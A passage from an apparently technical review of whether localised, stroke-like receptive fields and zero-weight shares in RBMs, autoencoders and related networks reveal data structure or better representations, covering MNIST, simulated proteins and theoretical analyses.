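The remaining zeros mark pixels where the images differ. People write 0s of different widths, so a pixel near the edge of the average 0 has ink in roughly half of the images, which gives little reason to set its weight to 1 rather than −1. Huang calls these zeros contour detectors, but a zero weight cannot detect anything because it passes on no signal.

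The formula also shows how β affects this choice. When the unit's weighted sum is large, a non-zero weight is worthwhile if its pixel agrees with the unit's state often enough. Let c be the average agreement, from 0 for a pixel that agrees half the time to 1 for one that always agrees. Per image, a non-zero weight raises the logarithm of the probability by about cβ/√N and costs about β²/(2N), so it is worthwhile when

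c > β/(2√N)

For β = 0.5 and 784 pixels, agreement in a little over 50.4% of the images is enough for a pixel to qualify, and almost every pixel does. For β = 10, the requirement rises to about 59%.

Huang observed this kind of change with 512 images, when raising β from 0.5 to 10 turned a centre full of non-zero weights into one made up mostly of zeros. Huang reports that the unit could still distinguish different digits but gives no score for this. The theory's approximation assumes that β is well below √N, which is 28 here, so it is less reliable near β = 10. Still, with the number of training images fixed, the number of zeros depended on β, which the researcher chose.

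Huang also applied the method to recordings of 160 cells in a salamander's retina. As Huang added data, the share of zeros again fell, almost to nothing, but the weights became either all 1 or all −1. The share of zeros can therefore fall even when the resulting feature has no internal structure.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tubiana and Monasson | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 400 | 1 |
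| Possible weights | Any number | −1, 0 or 1 |
| What increases | Training time | Number of training images |
| Non-zero share at the start | 100% | About 67% |
| Non-zero share at the end | About 10% | About 96% (digit 0, 512 images) |

The starting states explain only part of the difference. Tubiana and Monasson's share of non-zero weights began at its maximum, so it could only fall, while Huang's began lower and could rise. But if Tubiana and Monasson had started with normally distributed weights, which give a share of one third, the share would still have had to fall to reach 0.1.

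The measured share of zero weights also depends on whether the weights are continuous or discrete. A slight preference for ink gives a pixel a small weight in Tubiana and Monasson's network but a full-sized one in Huang's. Suppose the evidence supports a weight of 1 for half of a unit's pixels and 0.1 for the other half. With continuous weights, the participation ratio gives a non-zero share of 51%. If weights can only be 0 or 1 and the small ones all become 1, the share is 100%, although the evidence about each pixel is the same.

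A single hidden unit has to represent the whole digit, while each of 400 units can specialise in a small part. Tubiana and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated proteins. They varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 400 and kept the type of weight and the penalty the same. A lone unit had weights spread over the entire protein, and these closely resembled the first principal component. As the number of units grew, each concentrated on a smaller part, and the share of non-zero weights fell until there were 50 to 100 units. Beyond about 100, the extra units mostly duplicated existing ones.

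The weights also differ in strength. In Huang's model with β = 0.5, the sum of squared weights, including the factor β/√N, is about 0.24 when 4.2% of the weights are zero, compared with about 7 for Tubiana and Monasson's trained units. The comparison is rough because Huang's hidden unit is always −1 or 1, while their rectified units can have any positive activity. Still, it suggests that the two studies conflict less than they seem to, since zeros also became more common in Huang's model when β made the connections much stronger.

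The share of zero weights is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share before learning, the number of hidden units and the rule for counting zeros. A share of 90% could come from a large RBM that has learned strokes or only from the designer's choice of connections, and a share of 4% could come from weights that form a clear picture of the digit 0.

### Simulated proteins with known contacts

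Unlike handwritten digits, the simulated proteins come with a list of their true interactions, so a researcher can check whether a feature is correct. Each protein is a chain of 27 amino acids that folds to fill a 3 by 3 by 3 grid. There are 103,406 possible folds, and the energy of a fold depends on which amino acids end up next to each other. Tubiana and colleagues generated 36,000 sequences that each have a probability above 99.5% of folding into one chosen shape.

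In that shape, 28 pairs of sites touch, not counting neighbours along the chain. The amino acids at these sites tend to complement each other, for example by having opposite electric charges. The RBM received only the sequences, so the researchers could test whether its features picked out sites that touch.

Without a penalty, the weights did not become sparse. Many hidden units were weakly active for each sequence, and their weights had no simple interpretation. This differs from the MNIST result, where sparse strokes appeared without a penalty. Tubiana and colleagues note that the theory shows only that sparse weights are sufficient for a compositional representation. Correlated weights might produce one too, and training may not find sparse weights even when the data are made of parts.

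As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the weights became sparser and the RBM fitted the training sequences less well. On new sequences, the fit worsened only slightly at first, then sharply once the units could no longer represent all the important interactions. Many different sets of weights thus described the data about equally well, and the penalty selected one that people could interpret. The researchers chose a penalty strength just below the point where the fit worsened sharply.

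They suggest that the loss of fit from forcing the weights to be sparse can indicate how the data are structured. If the data are variations on a few prototypes, the fit should get much worse. A small loss, as with these proteins, suggests that the data are combinations of parts. This is a better use of sparsity than counting zeros, because it compares the sparse network with a less sparse one on the same data.

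They then compared the RBM with other methods, each with 100 hidden units or their equivalent. Sparse principal component analysis finds components with few non-zero weights. The noisy autoencoder is trained to restore sequences in which 20% of the amino acids have been replaced at random. A variational autoencoder represents each input by a range of probable hidden values instead of a single set. For these methods, they adjusted the penalties until the typical weight sparsity was similar to the RBM's. They counted the features that focus on two or three sites and checked whether those sites touch.

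| Method | Two-site features that are correct | Three-site features that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| Sparse principal components | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Noisy sparse autoencoder | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
| Sparse variational autoencoder, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Sparse variational autoencoder, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Only 8% of all possible pairs of sites are in contact, so every method did far better than chance on pairs. But methods with similar shares of zero weights differed greatly in accuracy. About 96% of the RBM's two-site features were correct, compared with 60% for sparse principal components.

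The table shows how often each method's features are correct, not how many of the 28 contacts each method found. The RBM has 47 correct two-site features for those 28 contacts, so some must cover the same contact. For example, two of its units focus on sites 3 and 26. One distinguishes between the two possible arrangements of opposite charges, and the other separates charged pairs from pairs that repel water. The variational autoencoders made few mistakes but used only about 20 of their 100 hidden variables.

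Tubiana and colleagues attribute the errors of sparse principal component analysis to its goal of reconstructing the data. The method has to compress each sequence from 540 numbers (27 sites with 20 possible amino acids each) to 100, so it groups sites that vary together, whether or not they interact. An RBM can use its biases to model variation at individual sites and its hidden units to model relationships between sites. Ordinary principal and independent component analysis, which had no sparsity penalty, mostly gave features spread over the whole protein.

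The RBM's units could also be used to control the sequences it generated. When the researchers held one unit at a high or low activity during generation, the charges at the sites with large weights changed as expected from the weights. The new sequences differed from the closest training example at about 40% of their sites but had a high probability of folding into the right shape.

One of the RBM's more informative features linked the charges at sites 1 and 26, which are far apart in the correct shape, so the feature was not localised. In a competing shape these sites are neighbours, and like charges on them repel each other, which discourages the protein from folding that way. Someone looking only for compact features would probably have dismissed this unit as noise.

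## Can two equally good networks have different receptive fields?

Many different sets of weights described the simulated proteins about equally well. In a linear network, two different sets of weights can perform exactly equally well, yet one can pass both the receptive-field and zero-weight tests while the other fails both.

### Rotating the hidden units

The hidden units of a linear autoencoder have no activation function. The encoder W turns an image x into activities h = Wx, and the decoder V turns the activities into a copy of the image, Vh. Now take any rotation R, a matrix that changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its length, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Replace W with RW and V with VRᵀ. The new copy is

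(VRᵀ)(RW)x = VWx

which is the same as the old copy for every image. The weight images have changed, however, because each new one is a mixture of the old ones.

A linear readout does equally well on both layers. If the old readout computes Uh, a readout with weights URᵀ computes the same outputs from the new activities, Rh. Rotation also preserves the sum of the squared readout weights, so the usual penalty on that sum is the same for both layers. Without a penalty, any invertible matrix can replace R if its inverse replaces Rᵀ.

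For example, suppose an autoencoder has four pixels and four hidden units, and each unit reads one pixel with a weight of 1. Twelve of its 16 encoder weights are zero, or 75%. A Hadamard matrix contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and its rows are perpendicular. Divided by two, the four-by-four version is a rotation, and it gives the new units these weights:

- ½, ½, ½, ½
- ½, −½, ½, −½
- ½, ½, −½, −½
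- ½, −½, −½, ½

None of them is zero. If the pixel values are (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), the new activities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3). The decoder recovers the first pixel's value, 0.8, by halving the sum of all four activities. For the second pixel, it adds the first and third activities, subtracts the other two and halves the result, which gives 0.2. The same procedure with other signs gives zero for the remaining pixels.

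A Hadamard matrix with 784 rows also exists, so an autoencoder with one unit for each MNIST pixel and 99.9% zero weights has an exact equivalent with no zero weights.

Nothing in training favors the version with zeros. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, every rotation of the final solution is equally likely, and almost all rotations mix all the units. So in a linear autoencoder, neither weight images nor zero counts can predict reconstruction error or the accuracy of a linear readout.

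The same freedom exists in an RBM with linear hidden units, those with the quadratic energy U(h) = h²/2. Its weights affect the probability of an image only through the couplings between pairs of pixels:

Jᵢₖ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼwₖⱼ

Rotating the hidden units leaves all these sums unchanged, provided the pixel biases change to compensate for any thresholds. Tubiana and colleagues conclude that the weights of one such unit can't be interpreted separately from the others'. Other kinds of hidden unit generally remove the exact tie, but near-ties can remain, as they did for the proteins.

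### What breaks the tie

Adding a penalty to the training objective can separate the two small autoencoders. The table compares their encoder weights and activities.

| | One-pixel units | Hadamard units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 75% | 0% |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute activities for the image (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute activities for the image (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

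A penalty on squared weights is the same for both networks. A penalty on absolute weights favours the one-pixel units regardless of the images, so the zeros it produces are weak evidence about the data. The positions of the zeros can still be informative, as they were for the proteins.

A penalty on absolute activities favours different units for different images. The one-pixel units have the smaller penalty when only one pixel has ink at a time, and the Hadamard units have the smaller penalty when all four pixels have ink together, because one Hadamard unit then represents the whole image and the other three are inactive. This is why Olshausen and Field's algorithm learned single pixels from one set of artificial images and full-frame gratings from another.

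Rectification can also break the tie, but only if something else, such as a penalty on activity, makes units silent for some images. Without biases, the Hadamard units have weighted sums of (½, −½, ½, −½) when only the second pixel has ink. Rectification turns the negative sums into zero, and the decoder then produces (½, ½, 0, 0), which spreads the ink over two pixels. The one-pixel units still copy the image exactly. But the Hadamard units can avoid this error with a bias of 1 each. Their sums are then never negative for pixel values between 0 and 1, so rectification changes nothing, and the decoder can subtract the extra constant.

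Lee and Seung required weights and activities to be zero or positive. This rules out the Hadamard units, because they need negative weights, but can still leave other solutions, depending on the data.

### Dropout and the look of a feature

Dropout silences a random selection of units at each training step. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) compared two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 rectified hidden units. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with dropout, keeping each hidden unit with a probability of one half. Individual weight images looked like edges, strokes and spots in the dropout network but showed no meaningful feature in the other. The two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so how well they copied digits does not explain why their weight images differed.

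Srivastava and colleagues attribute the change to less co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit can make errors that particular other units correct. With dropout, those other units are often missing, so each unit has to be useful alongside many combinations of other units.

The effect of dropout on a linear decoder can be written down exactly. Suppose each unit stays with probability p, and the activities of the remaining units are divided by p to keep their average unchanged. The expected squared error for an image is then

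‖x − Vh‖² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²hⱼ²

where vⱼ contains the outgoing weights of unit j. The extra term penalises units that have both large activities and large outgoing weights. It is the same for the one-pixel and Hadamard units, because all their outgoing weight images have length 1 and rotation preserves the total squared activity. Dropout therefore doesn't favour small features in every network. The strokes in the MNIST autoencoder probably depended on its rectified units and the structure of digits as well.

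Dropout had the opposite effect on the receptive fields of an RBM. Srivastava and colleagues trained two RBMs with 256 hidden units on MNIST. The standard one learned sharply defined strokes, and the one with dropout learned coarser features. The dropout RBM also had far fewer dead units and much sparser activities, although training did not penalise activity. Someone who judged the networks only by their strokes would conclude that dropout improved the autoencoder and made the RBM worse.

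### Why sharp edges produce localised fields

Whether one rotation of the hidden units is better than another can also depend on the data. If the data have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), whitening makes that distribution the same in every direction. Rotating the hidden units then doesn't change the distribution of their activities, so no objective based on that distribution can favor one rotation over another. Data with other distributions can still differ between directions after whitening.

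Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested the role of these distributions with artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew smooth random patterns from a Gaussian distribution and passed each pixel value through a function that levels off at both ends. When they first multiplied the values by a large number, most pixels ended up near one of two extremes, which gave the images sharp edges.

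Their network was fully connected, with 100 hidden units, and unlike the other networks here, it was trained with labels. It classified images by whether their pixel correlations extended over about a tenth or about a fifth of the frame, and was right more than 98% of the time. About half the units developed localised fields, and the rest wave patterns across the frame.

Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but none of the fields was localised. So the localised fields came from the sharp edges, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

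They measured the change with the inverse of the participation ratio, which rises as weights become sparser. In the pictures, the large weights formed compact patches.

A simplified model with one hidden unit explains the result. Its weights change under two influences. One depends on the covariance C, which contains the pairwise correlations. The other depends on the fourth-order cumulant:

ΔTᵢⱼₖₗ = ⟨xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ⟩ − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ

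The angle brackets are averages over images. The cumulant measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply, and it is zero for Gaussian data. In these images, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, so the covariance acts on each wave pattern separately. Without the cumulant, the unit's weights converge to a combination of a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt left the cumulant out of the calculation, the weights did not become localised at any level of edge sharpness. When they included it, sharper edges led to more localised weights.

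They also split the cumulant into simple components, much as principal component analysis splits a covariance matrix. The leading component was itself localised, and the width of the learned field closely followed the width of this component.

Localisation also depends on how long the network trains. In a smaller network with eight hidden units, performance on the sharp-edged images at first matched a prediction based only on pairwise correlations, but stopped matching it at about the time the weights began to localise. If training had stopped earlier, the network would have learned from the same data without developing localised fields.

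### Not every departure from a bell curve works

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, found a narrower condition for this type of network. They analysed one rectified unit trained on the same kind of task. Early in training, its weights change in proportion to

φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes and φ acts on each entry separately. The second term limits the overall size of the weights. The first determines their shape, through a function φ that depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. If φ rises faster than a straight line, weights in a region that is already strong grow faster than the others, and a peak forms. If it rises more slowly, the weights tend to become flat or wavy.

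Whether the receptive fields become localised depends mainly on the kurtosis of the pixel values (zero for a bell curve). Pixels that are always at one of two equally likely extremes have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, and produce localised fields, while pixel values with clearly positive kurtosis do not. Lufkin and colleagues varied the kurtosis in two families of artificial data and trained from 30 random starts for each setting. The weights were strongly localised when the kurtosis was negative and not localised when it was positive. In another test, the equation predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 runs.

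They also tried elliptical distributions, in which points of equal probability form ellipses. These can be far from Gaussian. In one case, the unit's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, but its weights still formed a wave. A non-Gaussian distribution is therefore not enough to make fields localised.

The condition applies to this kind of network, not to localisation in general. Independent component analysis learned localised fields from data with a kurtosis of 7.66, although the theory predicts that the network would not learn them from the same data. The method uses any departure from a bell curve, so the sign of the kurtosis doesn't matter.

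MNIST doesn't fit the theory's assumptions either. The analysis requires every pixel to have the same statistics, but in digit images these differ greatly between the centre and the border. If a black-and-white pixel has ink in a share q of images, its kurtosis is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 6, which is negative only when q is between about 21% and 79%. Many pixels near the border have ink in fewer than 21% of images. The theory therefore can't be used to predict whether a network will learn strokes from MNIST.

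### Localised fields without parts

An RBM can learn localised fields from data that contain no distinct parts. In *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* (2019), Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues trained one on rings of 100 black or white pixels in which neighbours tended to match. The data followed the Ising model from physics and had no strokes or special positions.

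Training an RBM with one hidden unit on 10,000 rings of pixels produced a single peak of large weights. The peak's width increased linearly with the correlation length, the distance over which pixels tend to match. Its position depended on the random starting weights. A field shifted to any other part of the ring would have described the data equally well, so this is another way equally good networks can have different receptive fields, even with non-linear units.

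The peaks spread out at roughly equal distances with three hidden units and covered the whole ring with 100. Harsh and colleagues then trained RBMs with one and three hidden units for much longer, using a million examples. The peaks kept their shape but drifted around the ring, long after the fit to new data would have stopped improving. Weight images from two stages of the same run could therefore show fields in different places without either being better.

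For weak correlations, a simplified equation explains why a peak forms. After rescaling, each weight changes in proportion to

wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₋₁ − wᵢ Σₖwₖ² + wᵢ³

The first two terms make neighbouring weights similar. The third holds back every weight in proportion to its size, and the last helps the largest weights grow fastest. In a continuous version of the equation, the stable peak is about 4.5 pixels wide at half its height, even as the correlation length approaches zero. The learning rule therefore sets a minimum field width, so the width only partly reflects the data.

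The peak appears only if there are enough examples. With N pixels and S examples, Harsh and colleagues estimate that the real correlations stand out from sampling noise when

e^(2β) > (1 + √(N/S))²

where β is the strength of the tendency for neighbours to match. For 100 pixels, this requires about 240 examples when β is 0.5, but about 9,000 when it is 0.1. With fewer examples, the RBM learns noisy weights that fit accidents of the training set. A noisy weight image can therefore mean that there was too little data, not that the data had no structure.

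In another experiment, each pixel had one of ten directions, and neighbours tended to point the same way. With about 12,500 to 50,000 examples, the hidden unit preferred certain directions but had weights all around the ring. Its field became localised in position only with more data. The same kind of network can therefore learn either a spread-out or a localised field from the same source, depending on the number of examples.

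### When is a decomposition unique?

Two equally good non-negative factorisations can have different features if the data cover only part of the possible range. Suppose every image has two pixels, each with at least half as much ink as the other. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce every image, but so can (2, 1) and (1, 2). Half the entries in the first pair are zero, while the second pair has no zeros. If some images have ink only in the left pixel and others only in the right, the second pair cannot reproduce them. The one-pixel features are then the only solution, except that their order and brightness can vary.

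Donoho and Stodden (2003) generalise this idea in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* The images that can be made from a set of non-negative features form a cone, which must contain all the data but no negative pixel values. They show that only one such cone exists if, roughly, some of the data are spread across the boundaries where pixel values are zero.

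They give examples of image collections that meet the conditions. Each image combines several parts, each of which can appear in several positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel that reveals its presence, and the collection must include every combination of positions. Four parts with four positions each require 256 images.

Handwritten digits don't meet these requirements. Strokes overlap, so a stroke may share all its pixels with other strokes, and people write only some of the possible combinations of strokes. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so digits may still have a unique decomposition into strokes, but this theorem doesn't show that they do.

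In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network trained to predict labels recovers the hidden variables behind its data. They assume that the logarithms of the label probabilities depend linearly on these variables, apart from a shared constant. If the layer has enough units, the best activities contain a linear mixture of the variables that matter for the labels. As in the linear autoencoder, individual units can still mix several variables. If the layer has too few units, the best activities are generally not a linear mixture of these variables.

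Zhou and Klindt add several conditions so that each unit represents one variable. The variables are non-negative and exponentially distributed, so they are often small and occasionally large. The layer has exactly as many units as variables. The units' activities can't be negative, their variance is fixed, and training favours a low average squared activity.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with a mean and variance of 1, and let a unit's activity be az₁ + bz₂. If the activity must have a variance of 1, then a² + b² = 1, and the average squared activity is 1 + (a + b)². This is 2 if the unit represents one variable and 3 if it mixes both equally, so minimizing it favors the unmixed version. If negative activities were allowed, the unit could lower it to 1 by subtracting one variable from the other in equal proportion.

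In simulations with ten random starts, every version of the network preserved nearly all the information about the variables, up to a linear mixture. But units matched single variables only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the activities could not be negative. Rectified units remained mixed when the variables came from the surface of a sphere, so non-negative activities are not enough unless the data also have a suitable structure. The theorem also assumes that the number of units matches the number of variables, and nobody knows that number for handwriting.

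Zhou and Klindt describe another way to recover the individual variables, even when each unit mixes several. Suppose no example has more than k active variables. Two different explanations of the same activities would then differ in at most 2k variables. If the matrix that mixes the variables never maps a non-zero difference of this size to zero, only one explanation is possible. A second algorithm can then recover the variables, although no individual unit represents just one of them. The weight images of individual units would look uninterpretable in such a layer, even though the units' activities together determine the variables.

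The second algorithm is often a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activities of another network using a few active features at a time. It also lacks a unique solution when there are more learned features than true ones, because many solutions can reconstruct the data. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on artificial data with known features. They found solutions with almost no reconstruction error whose learned features matched none of the true ones.

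A sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but the resulting features may not match how a person would divide the data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that under a standard penalty on activities, the best solution never includes a feature that turns on only while another is active. For example, some people write a 7 with a short bar across its stem. In a dataset of sevens, the bar never appears without the stem, so the best solution would not have one feature for the stem and another for the bar.

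Suppose the stem and the bar are perpendicular features of length 1, and images contain either the stem alone or both at equal strength. With separate features for the stem and the bar, the activities sum to 1 for the stem alone and 2 for both. If a length-1 feature for the whole crossed stem replaces the bar feature, the sums are 1 and √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reproduce the images exactly, but the penalty is lower with the crossed-stem feature. Finding that feature in a learned layer therefore would not show that the bar is inseparable from the stem in handwriting.

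Dorrell also shows that adding features makes the best solution divide the data more finely. In the limit, each feature represents a group of examples that differ only in overall strength. On digit images, these features would be prototypes. In Tubiana and colleagues' protein RBMs, by contrast, adding hidden units led to smaller features, so the effect of a larger layer depends on the training objective.

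### Is a localised field evidence about the data?

A localised field is evidence about the data if the same training method would have produced a different field from data without local structure. Illing and colleagues' fixed patches don't provide such evidence, because they would be localised whatever the network received. Ingrosso and Goldt's fields do, because Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations gave only waves. Their result is evidence of local structure beyond pairwise correlations, but not that images consist of separate parts, since the RBM's fields were localised even on the ring data, which had no separate parts.

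Researchers can check this by training on altered data. Tubiana and colleagues shuffled each site of their simulated proteins independently across the dataset, which preserved how often each amino acid appeared at each site but destroyed all relationships between sites. With enough shuffled data, any remaining feature should involve only one site, making it as sparse and localised as possible even though the data contain no combinations to discover.

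They therefore compared the strength of features learned from the original and shuffled data, training five times on each. For principal and independent component analysis, only a handful of features were stronger than those from shuffled data. For RBMs, the two sets of features were clearly separated, with or without a sparsity penalty, so even the hard-to-interpret features learned without the penalty reflected real relationships in the data.

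Repeating the training from different random starts is another useful check. If the runs perform equally well but their units are different mixtures of one another, the individual receptive fields are arbitrary. If the same units return in a different order, the data and the objective together determine them. Repetition can't separate the influence of the data from that of the objective, since a penalty that favours the crossed stem could produce it in every run. Changing the objective while keeping the data fixed helps show which features depend on the objective.

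## Do localised, stroke-like features make a better representation?

Rotating the hidden units of a linear network changes its weight images without changing what a linear readout can do. Most hidden layers are non-linear, so how their features look could still be related to how accurate a readout is. In experiments that record both, limiting units to small patches usually improves accuracy on images. The evidence is much weaker that the features must also be learned or look like strokes.

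### Prototypes against weights trained with labels

Krotov and Hopfield compared two networks with 2,000 hidden units each. One learned its hidden weights without labels, then kept them fixed while a readout learned the classes. The other learned all its weights from labelled images.

In the unsupervised network, an image with pixel values vᵢ changes a unit's weights wᵢ in proportion to

g × (vᵢ − I wᵢ), where I = Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ⁻² wⱼvⱼ

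The unit's input, I, equals the ordinary weighted sum when p is 2, and larger values of p give large weights more influence. Krotov and Hopfield got their best results with p = 4. The term I wᵢ stops the weights from growing without limit, and the sum of |wᵢ|ᵖ settles at 1. If a unit with a positive g received the same image repeatedly, its weights would become proportional to that image and then stop changing, which is how a prototype forms.

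Competition between units determines g. In the original rule, the units inhibit one another until only a few remain active, which is slow to simulate. The faster version ranks the units by I for each image. The top unit has g = 1 and moves towards the image. One lower-ranked unit, such as the second, has g = −0.4 on MNIST and moves away from the image, which discourages two units from learning the same pattern. The other units don't change.

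To classify digits, the network raises each positive weighted sum to the power n and sets negative sums to zero. Krotov and Hopfield froze the hidden weights and tried several values of n. The error was lowest at about 4.5, where doubling a positive weighted sum makes a unit about 23 times as active. Accuracy therefore depends on the activation function as well as the weight images.

On MNIST, the unsupervised network had a test error of 1.52%, against about 1.5% for the network trained with labels. The unsupervised network's weight images were mostly prototypes, with some smaller features such as a slanted line and a corner. Those of the network trained with labels looked very different, so two layers can be about equally useful for this task without having similar weight images.

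On CIFAR-10, the unsupervised network had a higher error than the network trained with labels (49.25% against 44.74%), although its weight images contained recognisable prototypes and smooth areas of colour while the other network's were speckled. Its error on the training images was also high, at 44.95%, so the readout could not separate the classes well even on images it had learned from. The label-trained network could reach zero training error if training continued. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the weights look, because labels also provide information about which differences between images matter.

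Krotov and Hopfield still preferred their own features on MNIST, because someone could exploit the label-trained network's large border weights to make adversarial images (images altered to cause mistakes). If a unit has weights of 0.1 on 50 border pixels, filling those pixels with ink adds 5 to its weighted sum. Test accuracy would not reveal this weakness because ordinary digits almost never have ink there. But Krotov and Hopfield did not test either network on adversarial images, and zero border weights would not stop an attacker from changing pixels in the middle. Journé and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer networks trained with a related competitive rule were more robust to adversarial attacks. This gives some support to this kind of learning, but it does not show that zero border weights make a network more robust.

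### Small patches without learning

Illing and colleagues separated the effect of small receptive fields from the effect of learning. They connected each of 5,000 hidden units to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and set the weights in different ways. Some networks had random weights that stayed fixed during training. Others had fixed Gabor filters (stripes that fade out towards their edges) with random orientations and sizes. In other networks, the hidden units learned principal components, independent components or a sparse code without labels.

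| Hidden weights | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (readout on raw pixels) | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| Random, fixed | 98.4% | 52.0% |
| Random Gabor filters, fixed | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Principal components | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| Independent components | 98.8% | 53.9% |
| Sparse coding | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Trained with labels | 98.8% | 58.3% |

On MNIST, using fixed random weights in patches closes 6.5 points of the 7-point accuracy gap between raw pixels and the best network. The images of these weights are small squares of noise, which are localised but don't look like strokes. Learning independent components instead improves accuracy by another 0.4 points, or 40 test images. Sparse coding does no better than random weights, and principal components do 0.2 points worse. On CIFAR-10, independent components are again the only unsupervised method to beat random weights, by 1.9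 points. Principal components do 1.2 points worse than random weights, and sparse coding does 1.8 points worse.

The Gabor filters outperform random weights by 0.5 points on MNIST and 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, so the pattern inside a patch matters. But the designers supplied that pattern, and none of the unsupervised methods found a better one.

Sparse coding shows the clearest gain from locality. Its error on MNIST fell from about 4% with every unit connected to the whole image to 1.6% with each unit connected only to a patch. When the hidden layer was large, fully connected random weights did better than fully connected sparse coding. Illing and colleagues also varied the width of the random patches from 1 pixel to the full 28. A width of about 10 worked best, and its advantage was greatest in large layers. The network trained with labels gained only slightly from patches.

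For principal and independent components, switching from full images to patches changed more than locality. These methods can produce at most 784 features from 784 pixels, while 500 separate patches with ten components each provide 5,000. Illing and colleagues also set negative activities to zero in the patch versions, because otherwise the methods would have remained linear and learned much the same features. Random weights and sparse coding are therefore fairer tests of what patches contribute.

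Patches reduce the number of weights. Connecting 5,000 units to all 784 pixels takes 3.92 million weights, while connecting them to patches of 100 pixels takes 500,000. Coates and Ng, in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, point out that limiting fan-in this way reduces the computation and data needed for training. These savings can't explain why patches also help when the weights are random and fixed, since those weights need no training. A likely reason is that a random sum over a patch depends on only one piece of the digit, while a random sum over the full frame changes with any variation in the handwriting.

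Patches can be groups of related inputs instead of squares of neighbouring pixels. Coates and Ng's method picks an input at random and groups it with the inputs most related to it, typically 200 in all. To measure how related two inputs are, it removes the ordinary correlation between them and then checks whether their squared values rise and fall together. Coates and Ng designed the method for higher layers, where the inputs no longer have a clear spatial layout, and saw little point in using it on raw pixels. Like BCPNN's rewiring, it limits units to related inputs without using the inputs' positions.

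### From strokes to whole digits

The experiments so far compared networks with different learning rules or wiring. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) changed how the features look by varying a single setting, k. Their autoencoder computes a weighted sum for each of 1,000 hidden units, keeps the k largest sums and sets the rest to zero. It reconstructs the digit from those k units and adjusts only their weights.

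With k = 100, the weight images are very local. With k = 40, they show longer strokes, because fewer units have to represent each digit. With k = 10, they resemble whole digits and no longer divide the image into parts. A very small k can also leave many units unused, because the same few are selected repeatedly. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with a large k and reducing it over the first half of training.

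Classification was best at intermediate values of k. On MNIST, a readout on the hidden activities had an error of 1.54% with k = 40, 1.35% with k = 25 and 2.10% with k = 10. Makhzani and Frey considered the features at k = 100 too primitive for a linear classifier to combine, but gave no MNIST error for them. The pattern was similar on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, where a network with 4,000 hidden units had an error of 10.4% with k = 200, 8.6% with k = 150 and 9.5% with k = 75.

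The MNIST error changes by only 19 test images between k = 40 and k = 25, which could easily be chance. Between k = 25 and k = 10 it changes by 75 images, about four standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent. These results are fairly strong evidence that whole digits make worse features here, but weak evidence for a best stroke length.

The setting k affects the number of units active during classification as well as the weight images. Makhzani and Frey kept a multiple of k units active, choosing the multiple on held-out images. At k = 25 the multiple was three, so the readout received 75 active units. Part of the peak may come from the number of active units rather than from what their weights looked like. Training with different values of k and then giving every readout the same number of active units would separate these effects.

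The k-sparse features gave a more accurate readout than features learned with dropout, but this advantage disappeared when Makhzani and Frey used labels to adjust the hidden weights as well. The k-sparse network's error fell from 1.35% to 1.08%, while the dropout autoencoder's fell from 1.80% to 1.05%. The same network without any unsupervised training had an error of 1.60%, so the starting weights still mattered.

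### The same features with different encoders

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, trained four kinds of model on small patches of colour photographs. Two were autoencoders and RBMs, both with a penalty on average activity. The other two were clustering methods, including K-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of its patches. They then applied the learned features across each full image, added up each feature's activity in each quarter, and passed the totals to a linear classifier.

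On whitened patches, K-means learned sharply localised centres that looked very much like the features of the autoencoder and RBM, although it follows much the same principle as a winner-take-all network and so might be expected to learn prototypes. An average of small, whitened patches can look like an edge, much as BCPNN's averaged pieces of digits look like strokes.

Whitening made the features of all four methods more clearly localised, but it did not reliably improve accuracy in all of them. The clustering methods became much more accurate. The effect on autoencoders and RBMs was inconsistent, and an RBM's large gain with 100 features disappeared when it had more features.

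Coates and colleagues got a larger effect by changing how K-means features respond to a patch. In "hard" encoding, the nearest centre has an activity of 1 and all others 0. In "triangle" encoding, the activity of feature k is

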